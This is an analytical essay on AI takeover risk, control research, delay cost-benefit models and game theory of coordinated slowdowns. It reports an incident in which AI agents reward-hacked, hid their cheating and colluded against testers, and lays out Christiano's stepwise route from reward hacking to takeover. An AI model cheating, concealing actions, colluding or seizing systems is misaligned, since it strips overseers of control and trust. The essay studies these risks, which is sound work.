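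Reading models' reasoning is still useful. The investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives in July only because the agents had written down so much of their reasoning. Monitoring did not prevent the attack, but it let the investigators explain it within weeks. Before the attack, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, expected that people would probably be able to read models' reasoning for years to come, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with an AI podcast. Whether they can depends partly on companies, which could make some models more capable by letting them reason in a form that no person can read.

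### Reasons to think control is working

The damage so far has been modest. Christiano himself described the July attack and similar events as "very small-scale harms" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and the models rarely do anything worse than make a mistake. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment probably won't happen.

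In November, Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, debated Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. Patel (2026), who hosted them, writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that one of their main disagreements was whether the good behaviour of most current models predicts how models that are much stronger would treat people. Good behaviour is real evidence against the idea that training produces random goals. But it is weaker evidence that models will not cheat when they could gain by it, because most users never put them in that position.

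Developers also rate the risk as low in the documents they publish with new models, and METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of its mid-July models. A low rating can mean that a model would not cause a catastrophe even if it were able to, or that it lacks the ability. If the ratings rest mainly on lack of ability, they will not hold as models become more capable, and a series of low ratings does not show that control is improving.

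An experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025 offers better evidence of progress. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and four other teams had three days to find out what it was. Three succeeded, all with access to the model's inner workings and training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. The experiment shows that investigators can uncover a hidden goal in at least some models. However, the first team had planted this goal deliberately, and the investigators knew there was something to find.

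Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution, thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working when AI goes from human-level to superintelligent (Reed, 2026). That seems the fairest reading of the evidence, because today's methods work most of the time on today's models, but the belief that they will work on a superintelligence rests mainly on hope.

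### Christiano's route to a takeover

In three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano argued that an ordinary fault like the one in July could grow into a catastrophe. He defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen fighting the US military. He said there was a high risk of such a takeover within three years.

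His argument does not need a model that hates people or has a secret plan from the start. It goes roughly like this:

1. Training rewards models for high scores, and they learn to pursue them.
2. Agents find that cheating is the easiest way to a high score, and that people will penalise them if they notice. They begin to hide what they are doing.
3. More capable agents treat people as the main obstacle. They would prefer people to be distracted, or to rely on systems that the agents have already compromised.
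4. The agents gain control of their own company's systems, and the company can't undo this at a price it can afford.
5. They spread across the internet, take over other companies and recruit human allies, until governments can no longer stop them.

The agents in July went through the first two steps and, if Christiano's account is right, a small part of the fourth. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises his view that the two main things missing from the attack were agents that saw people as obstacles to overcome and the ambition to take over completely.

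The third step, in which agents that cheated to get their reward go on to seize wider control, is the most questionable. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that many people doubt such an incident could escalate, and he lists several ways it could end better. The agents might get their reward and not try to control anything else, they might stop because of the risks of going further, or people might notice in time.

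Christiano answers that the reward isn't secure while people can take it back. OpenAI would cancel any scores its agents had given themselves, so agents that cared about keeping those scores would have a reason to stop OpenAI from finding out or interfering. MIRI reasons the same way about a machine whose goal is to prove theorems. The argument holds only if the agents care about keeping their scores in the long run, and nobody has shown that training has this effect. The July agents planned for days, longer than many researchers had expected, but a takeover would require them to go on caring about their scores long after the test was over.

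The last two steps depend more on capability than on motive. Christiano thinks that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he expects such systems to have advantages in hacking, manipulation, new weapons and controlling robots. Switching them off would require many people to agree while the systems worked to prevent agreement. Any company or country that stopped using AI would also fall behind those that kept using it. Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) describes the result as a much larger Hugging Face incident that ends with the overthrow of the US government.

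Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and former banker, thinks that other AI systems would prevent this. According to Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he argues that AI is a "multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data centre and rival systems keep any single one from taking control of the future. The objection works against one rogue system that faces many loyal ones, but less well if the others share its fault because their developers trained them the same way. In July hundreds of separate agents cooperated against the people who were testing them, rather than reporting one another.

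### What Christiano thinks would lower the risk

Christiano says the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes for much better odds because he doesn't expect people to build it as fast as possible, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies.

Paul Christiano would begin with security. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he argues that laboratories should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, a company could find a dangerous fault and stop, but a thief could steal the model and continue. In his last lecture, he also called for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, so that companies could slow down sharply when it mattered most.

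He is less hopeful about a technical solution. Fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help with the next few generations of models, but he gives no current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. He expects human feedback to stop working at some point, because people cannot judge work they do not understand. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is looking for a method that would not depend on such judgements, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10 percent than 50 percent.

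Using several control methods together raises the chance that at least one works, but by less than it would if the methods were independent. Five independent methods, each with a 30 percent chance of working, would give an 83 percent chance that at least one did. Most of today's methods, however, need someone to judge whether a model is behaving well, and those methods will fail together if that becomes impossible.

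The industry's main hope is that AI itself will work out how to control such systems. More capable models could do years of safety research in months, and this might work very well for problems with a clear measure of success. On other problems, a model that has learned to please its graders could produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong. People might not catch the errors, because they would be relying on the model for work they could not do themselves.

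### What the probabilities rest on

In the interview with Patel, Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also estimated about a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if nobody slows down. These figures are roughly consistent, since a 50 percent chance of takeover after superintelligence arrives would put the overall risk at about 17 percent. Consistency doesn't make the estimates correct, however, and he says himself that he has no quantitative model for the risk and no set of similar past events to compare it with.

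Hinton's figures show how imprecise such estimates can be. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) applies his estimate of 10 to 20 percent to the next thirty years. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he puts the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20 percent and warns that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". In 2024, his own estimate was above 50 percent.

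Surveys give lower figures. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 0.38 percent. The tournament took place before ChatGPT, and neither the researchers surveyed nor the tournament's participants knew about agents like those of 2026.

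| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if developers build as fast and easily as they can | Not stated | About 50% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Hinton | AI ends humanity | Thirty years | 10–20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | 100 years | 5% |
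| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Prakash Narayanan | "Doom" | By 2050 | 0% |

These numbers can't be meaningfully averaged because they describe different events. People could survive a takeover, so Christiano's figure for a takeover should be higher than his figure for extinction. In April 2023, he estimated a 22 percent chance of a takeover, a 20 percent chance that most people would die within ten years after someone built powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that time. Quoting the last figure as his "probability of doom" could make him sound about twice as worried as quoting either of the others.

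Narayanan's estimate of zero chance of doom depends even more clearly on what counts as doom. He gives a 5 percent chance that everyone will have replaced their human body with a silicon one by 2050, which many people would count as doom but he does not.

The estimates also depend on different assumptions about what people will do. Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds applies to the fastest and easiest course, whereas survey respondents each had to guess how careful developers and governments would be. If a warning persuades governments to act and the disaster does not happen, that would not show the warning was wrong.

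Even for a single event, the answer would depend on how we averaged the forecasts. If one forecaster says 50 percent and another says 0.4 percent, the ordinary average is about 25 percent. Many statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 6 percent. With that method, a single answer of zero would make the whole group's average zero. Adding more forecasters does not necessarily help, because many of them have read the same arguments and each other's estimates. The result also depends on whom we ask, since people who were already worried about AI are more likely to choose to work on AI safety.

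The figures are still useful for checking how much a decision depends on whose estimate is right. The British limit for industrial risks is roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. Spread evenly over the period, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about half that limit, and the tournament experts' 3 percent is about four times the limit. Frontier AI would therefore fail an ordinary safety standard on every estimate in the table except the superforecasters' and Narayanan's. The risk would look acceptable by that standard only if both of those estimates were close to right and the informed people who disagree were badly wrong.

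### What researchers could do with more time

Researchers could begin by finding out why the July attack happened. METR wants outsiders to trace such behaviour to the training that reinforced it and to check whether the developer's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then, the model that misbehaved may be out of date and its successor may have had the same kind of training.

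With more time, researchers could also retrain a model without the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour disappears. They could design tests that models do not recognise, and measure how much developers lose by keeping reasoning readable. None of this requires a breakthrough, but some of it requires companies to share models and training records they now keep secret. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave a reason for urgency in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, where she called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

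More time helps only if control improves faster than capability. Researchers could measure this by repeating Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment on every new frontier model. An independent team would plant faults in some copies of the model, and a second team would have a fixed budget and two weeks to find them without knowing which copies had them. If the second team found 60 percent of the faults in one generation, 75 percent in the next and 90 percent in the one after, with no increase in false alarms, control would be improving faster than capability. A falling share would mean the opposite, even if the models behaved well in public.

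Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the experiment would need a second part. Researchers would take a remedy that had stopped cheating in one generation of models and apply it unchanged to the next, before anyone had studied the new model's faults. The remedy would have to work the first time, because developers might get only one attempt with a superintelligence. If remedies kept working the first time over several large jumps in capability, and on tests that the models did not detect as tests, that would be the first direct evidence against MIRI's claim that lessons from weak systems do not carry over to strong ones.

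## What a delay costs and what it buys

Researchers would need time for such experiments, and people would die of curable diseases in the meantime. StatisticsTimes (2025) puts deaths from all causes at about 173,000 a day, using United Nations figures. If a superintelligence could save all of these people, a year's delay would lead to roughly as many deaths as the Second World War. Whether the delay would be justified depends on how many of these deaths a superintelligence could really prevent and how much danger the delay would remove.

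### What people might have to wait for

Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure "most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". He has a personal reason to care, since he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. His forecast has become bolder, because he now counts the 5 to 10 years from today. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrived.

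The medical results so far are encouraging but much smaller. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 29 percent more cancers with much less work. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of a lung-scarring drug it had found with AI. Patients on the most effective dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. But the trial had only 71 patients, too few to show that the drug works.

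Amodei has suggested in an interview that clinical trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (extract on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, 2026), the science writer Ruxandra Teslo replies that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier. She gives the example of osteoporosis. Scientists can test osteoporosis drugs well before they reach patients, but trials for chronic diseases need so many people that the cost puts investors off. She also argues that AI can't design good drugs until it has learned from rich human data, much of which has to come from small early trials.

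Even if clinical trials are slow, a delay in superintelligence would still delay the cures it finds. A cure that needs eight years of trials would reach patients a year later if superintelligence arrived a year later. But governments could use the extra year to open more trial sites and simplify the rules. If that cut the trials to seven years, patients would get the cure as soon as they would have without the delay.

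A cure also has to reach people. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the middle of the last century, but the disease still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poor countries. The assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death therefore sets a very generous upper limit on the lives it could save.

The economic evidence is similar. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer-support workers solve 15 percent more problems an hour. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers and found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Both studies predate today's agents, so they probably understate what AI can do now, but the gains they found are a long way from the 10 percent annual growth that some economists use as an optimistic scenario. American output per person has grown by about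 2 percent a year for 150 years.

### The break-even point

We can work out how much safety a year's delay must buy. Let *d* be the share of people who die in a year and *f* the share of those deaths that a superintelligence would prevent. The delay then costs a share *f* × *d* of the people alive. If it also lowers the chance of extinction by Δ, it saves a share Δ of them on average. Waiting saves more of the people now living if

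Δ > *f* × *d*

*How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 63 million deaths in 2025 and a population of about 8.2 billion, so the annual death rate, *d*, is 0.77 percent. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, gives the same rate, 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people. If superintelligence would prevent every death at once, a year's delay has to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.77 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to below 9.23 percent. If it would prevent 30 percent of deaths, the delay has to cut the risk by more than 0.23 points.

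Even these figures slightly favour speed, because they leave out the chance that the launch fails. If the launch has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, the patients it was meant to save have only a four-in-five chance of being saved, and the bar drops from 0.77 to 0.62.

The bar also depends on what we count.

| What counts | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
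| Lives of people now alive | 0.77 points |
| Their years of life, with ordinary lifespans | 0.29 points |
| Their years of life, if survivors live for many centuries | 0.77 points |
| Lives, including everyone born in the next 1,000 years | 0.045 points |

All four rows assume that superintelligence would prevent every death during the year of delay. The second row is lower because most people who die are old, whereas extinction would also kill children. It assumes that a person saved from death would live another 15 years on average, while the average person alive today has 40 years left. The 15-year figure is invented, but the true figure is likely to shrink as populations age. The United Nations projects that more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or older by the late 2050s, up from 17 percent in 1995.

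The prospect of very long lives raises the bar for justifying a delay again, but only to its original level. Someone who dies the year before a cure for ageing loses centuries of life, and so does everyone else if the launch goes wrong. The length of those lives therefore cancels out of the comparison, although people often cite it as a reason to hurry.

The reduction in risk needed to justify a delay falls most when future generations are counted. About 132 million babies were born in 2025, and a thousand years at that rate would add 132 billion people. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a year's delay would hardly affect them. But the required reduction does not fall to zero, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits. If pandemics and nuclear war carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and a superintelligence would remove that risk, each year of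 delay has to cut the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed such background dangers against the risk of the launch and was surprised how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them.

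### Bostrom's operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to spread worry about superintelligence with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, now argues that people alive today should often accept a high risk to get it soon. He compares developing it to surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, because the patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

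His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If a superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or *x* is below about 97.1 percent. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the risk must be below 33.3 percent.

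Those limits sound like a licence to hurry, but they come from comparing a launch today with no launch ever. A patient would also ask what the odds will be next year. Bostrom therefore builds a second model, in which safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. If people launch after *t* years, their expected years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

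Here p₀ is the risk of a launch today and *r* is how fast safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The first half of the formula is the life people can expect before the launch. The second half multiplies three things: the chance of living to see it, the chance that it goes well and the length of life afterwards. The best time to wait is

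t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work cuts it by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eight months, followed by a launch with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. But he sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5 percent to match the 40 years that people have left to live. The actual rate is 0.77 percent, less than a third of that. His figure is a reasonable average over a lifetime, because death rates rise with age, but it greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a delay of a few years.

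The difference is large. The middle column below comes from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column uses the same formula with the actual death rate.

| Starting risk | Safety progress a year | Bostrom's wait | Wait at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
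| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |

The 11 years in the fourth row should be closer to 10, because today's population would be older by then and dying faster. The risk at launch would still fall to about 6 or 7 percent. With a more realistic death rate, Bostrom's method can therefore support a delay much longer than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for.

If safety work progresses very slowly, there is no reason to wait, because each year of delay still leads to deaths and removes almost no risk. The wait is also short if progress is very fast, since the work is soon done.

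Other assumptions also change the answer. People who care less about years in the distant future have less reason to gamble for a very long life. At a 50 percent starting risk with no progress on safety, Bostrom's basic model favours launching at once, but it favours never launching if the future is discounted by 3 percent a year. He also considers people who value their 1,000th year less than their 50th. He notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, although the gamble would leave their expected years unchanged.

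Bostrom's most useful idea is that safety research will speed up once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study that system rather than weaker ones. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall". In one version of his model, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent after that. With rates like these, the best strategy in the model is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

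The plan depends on developers being able to contain a finished superintelligence while they study it. If MIRI is right, people could lose control at that point. A system that writes the code and runs the computers inside its own laboratory can do great damage without a public launch, as OpenAI's agents showed on a smaller scale in July. Bostrom's model includes a risk from launching the system but none from the system before launch, so its results are bound to favour building the system quickly.

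Häggström, who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls its case for speed "abhorrent". By Bostrom's reasoning, someone Häggström's age should be less willing to wait than a student, because he has less time left for a cure to arrive. Bostrom allows that people may also care about their grandchildren, and he does not claim to have settled what governments should do. He also appears to have written a LessWrong reply about the paper's focus on people now alive, saying he "would not argue that this is the correct stance".

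### Jones's trade between growth and survival

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with money rather than medicine. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for every year people use it. They should keep using it until

v(c) = g ÷ δ

where *g* is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and spend about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, they should stop when v reaches 10.

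How long people should run the AI depends on how much they gain from being richer, which Jones describes with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income brings the same gain in well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra money soon matters much less, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 percent. These results assume an annual risk of 1 percent. If it is 2 percent, they should never start, for either value of γ.

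Jones then assumes that all the risk comes at once, and asks how large a risk people should accept rather than give up AI forever. The answer is 4.9 percent when γ is 2 and 1.9 percent when γ is 3. Even infinite wealth would raise the 4.9 percent only to 7.1 percent, because there is a limit to how much people can enjoy wealth. If AI also improves medicine enough to halve the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent when γ is 2. Longer life can offset the risk of extinction because, as Jones puts it, the two are "in the same units".

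Like Bostrom's 97 percent, these limits are flawed because they leave out the option of building AI a little later. Jones himself acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. Adding a one-year delay to his formulas gives very different figures.

| Assumptions | Most risk worth taking, if the alternative is never | Least cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
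| γ near 1, faster growth only | 35% | 0.72 points |
| γ of 2, faster growth only | 4.9% | 0.19 points |
| γ of 2, faster growth and half the death rate | 29% | 0.64 points |

Someone who would accept a 29 percent risk rather than never have AI should still wait a year if that would lower the risk to 28 percent. The large numbers in these papers are reasons to oppose a permanent ban, but they provide very little reason to oppose a short delay.

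Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. The results of such work can be sensitive to coding errors. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error that had made the program stop at a nearby answer instead of finding the best one. The corrected version found that some pause was worthwhile in cases where the original had found none.

### How much risk a year removes

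Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on Δ, which nobody has measured. Bostrom assumes a rate of safety progress, and Jones doesn't include one. Amodei says a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk but gives no figure.

They would have to show that a year's delay removes at least the share of the total risk given in the table, which counts the lives of people now alive.

| Risk without the delay | If every death is preventable | If 30% are |
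|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | More than all of it | 61% |
| 5% (AI researchers, 2023) | 15% | 5% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

People who think the risk is tiny can consistently argue for speed, because a delay could remove very little danger. For anyone who puts the risk at 10 percent or more, fairly little progress on safety, far short of solving alignment, would be enough to justify a year's delay.

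Some evidence suggests the year would be productive. Developers have found causes and fixes for ordinary faults, and Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But fixing many faults may not reduce the risk much. If most of the danger lies in systems that hide their goals, researchers could fix many lesser faults and still leave Δ close to zero.

Even if a delay doesn't make a system safer, it can help by giving people time to learn how dangerous the system is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent, so launching now carries an average risk of 25.5 percent. If a year of testing could show which it is, people could launch if the risk is 1 percent and keep working if it is 50 percent. That would be worth far more than 0.77 points. But no test that good exists yet, and Bostrom points out that its value depends on whether the people in charge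 would act on a bad result.

Δ can also be negative. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, including several that opponents of a slowdown have raised, such as driving the work to less careful countries. Others get less attention. An exemption for national security could move AI from companies to armies. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. A temporary halt might become permanent if each generation of officials prefers to leave the dangerous decision to the next. These objections apply to badly designed delays, so a fair estimate of Δ has to be for a particular law or agreement and account for its likely loopholes.

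Spending more on safety, like delaying AI, can reduce the risk. Jones values an American life at about $10 million, which makes a cut of one percentage point in the risk of death worth about $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of spending. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists a later paper of his on how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risk. If more money can get next year's safety research done this year, nobody has to die waiting for it. A government that refuses a delay because people would die during it should therefore spend very heavily on safety, and so should the AI companies.

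### Whether anyone may make this trade

All of these sums give equal weight to a death from cancer and a death caused by a superintelligence. Many people would say that rights forbid this. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs. Philosophers such as John Rawls and Robert Nozick argued that adding up gains and losses across a population ignores that each person has only one life, and that someone else's gain does not make up for losing it. On this view, a company that exposes people to a 10 percent chance of death wrongs them, whatever diseases it hopes to cure.

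An obvious objection is that a delay also leaves people to die. A woman with a fatal illness has not consented to wait, and it will not comfort her family to hear that the delay respected everyone's rights. Governments also have a duty to protect life, so they cannot disregard her death.

But the two cases differ in where the danger comes from. The patient dies of a disease, and the delay postpones a cure that does not yet exist and might never have come anyway. The company would create the danger itself, which most legal systems treat as worse than failing to remove one.

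Bostrom's surgery analogy defends the gamble better, because the patient takes the risk for his own benefit. Nobody would be sacrificed for anyone else if a launch improved every person's prospects, but it would not. A man of 85 has roughly a 10 percent chance of dying within a year, so a year's delay is worthwhile for him only if it cuts the launch risk by about 10 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance, and should want to wait for any cut larger than that. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that it favours speed, because the old, the sick and the poor are worse off and have a stronger claim to help. His point about fairness is serious, but accepting it means asking healthy young people to risk their lives for others, which the surgery analogy was meant to avoid.

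The patient in his surgery analogy also signs a consent form. Nobody has asked the people whom a superintelligence would put at risk for their consent, and they have no way to opt out.

Refusing to weigh numbers at all doesn't work either, since even driving imposes small risks on people who never agreed to them. It is more reasonable to let people impose small risks on one another under rules that benefit everyone, but not large ones. The size of the risk then matters, and so does Δ.

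The calculations are least reliable on the rights test. Bostrom's formula can include the quality of life after a launch, so we can use it to describe a tyranny. If life under a superintelligent police state were worth a tenth as much as life today but lasted 1,400 years, the formula would still favour launching over forty years of free life at any extinction risk below 71 percent. Hardly anyone would choose that for their children, so the formula doesn't measure what most people want from a longer life.

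## Whether companies and states can slow down together

Delaying for a year adds little safety if a less careful rival uses that time to take the lead. Opponents of a slowdown often assume this would happen, while supporters hope an agreement could prevent it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show what kind of agreement would work.

### Two games

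Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to wait or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other waits.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

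Suppose A and B are two companies or states, and each must choose whether to race or wait. If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by waiting. A therefore races whatever B does, and B does the same for the same reason. Each ends up with 2, although both would get 3 if they waited together. A promise to wait does not help, because each side gains by breaking it. But if somebody could impose a penalty of 2 points on whoever races, racing would bring only 2 if the other side waited and 0 if it raced, so both would wait.

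In an assurance game, each side would rather wait together than win alone.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A wants to wait if B waits, so the pact needs trust but no penalties. With these numbers, A should wait if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If the payoff for being left behind were −4 instead of 1, A would have to be about 86 percent sure. Good inspections make A more confident that B will wait. They also let A respond sooner if B cheats, which reduces the harm to A.

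Which game two rivals are in depends partly on how dangerous they think the race is. Say that waiting together is worth 1, winning alone is worth W, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. If racing brings a catastrophe with probability q, then racing alone is worth (1 − q) × W, and it beats waiting only if

q < 1 − 1 ÷ W

A government that thinks victory is worth twice as much as a shared result should race unless the risk is above 50 percent. If it thinks victory is worth only a tenth more, it should wait once the risk passes about 9 percent. Someone who puts the risk at zero, as Jensen Huang does, will always see a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides may disagree about which game they are playing. If one of them would race no matter what, the other has no reason to wait, so a pact has to be strong enough to restrain the side that worries less.

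Rivals can sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without any penalties, because they meet again. With the numbers above, a side that cheats once gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round if the other side stops cooperating. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below one half. AI companies release models every few months, which should help them cooperate. But if one of them set off a runaway loop of self-improvement, there might be no later round in which to punish it. A pact is therefore easier to keep while nobody is close to winning.

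### What the companies did this autumn

The Jakarta Post's opinion piece applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies, and the comparison mostly fits. The company that wins the race would collect the profits, while people outside it would bear most of the risk. In July, *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed, described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A joint promise is also harder to keep with more than two players. If five companies each independently have a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all five keep it is only 59 percent.

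The delays of autumn 2026 were a small test of whether companies can slow down together. While OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic postponed its next run, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

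A company has to train a model before it can release it, so Google had probably done most of this work before Anthropic told investors about its delay on 26 October. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November, so not all of Google's rivals were waiting. The releases show that one company's delay did not stop the others, but they do not show that the others sped up because of it. Knowing whether Google brought its next training run forward would be more revealing, but outsiders cannot see that.

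Anthropic postponed its training and Meta held back Muse, although nobody forced them to. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no company would wait alone. A careful company may attract better recruits or have fewer embarrassing accidents, for example, so it may lose little from a short wait. But Anthropic will not adopt the 60-day wait unless its rivals have to do the same. Companies may therefore manage short delays voluntarily, but they are unlikely to manage long ones without a penalty for racing.

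### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Companies could write such a penalty into a contract, but the contract might be illegal under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They say a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. As evidence of an agreement, they cite the employees' letter and the public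 replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave on the day of Amodei's first essay.

That looks like weak evidence. Courts usually want proof that rivals made a commitment to each other, and chief executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily made one. The Supreme Court also lets competitors petition the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition, and the employees' letter was addressed to the government. A signed pact with dates and limits would supply the proof that this lawsuit seems to lack.

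A safety motive might not protect such a pact from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden engineers to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress decides whether competition is good for the public. American courts have been more lenient toward shared safety standards that an industry sets fairly. An agreement not to train models without certain safeguards is therefore easier to defend in court than an agreement not to train any before March.

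*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) applies a similar European precedent to AI. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes better than the law required. AI companies would say that they were holding back a danger, whereas the carmakers were holding back a benefit to the public. Still, a cautious lawyer would notice that both cases involve rivals agreeing on how far to develop a technology.

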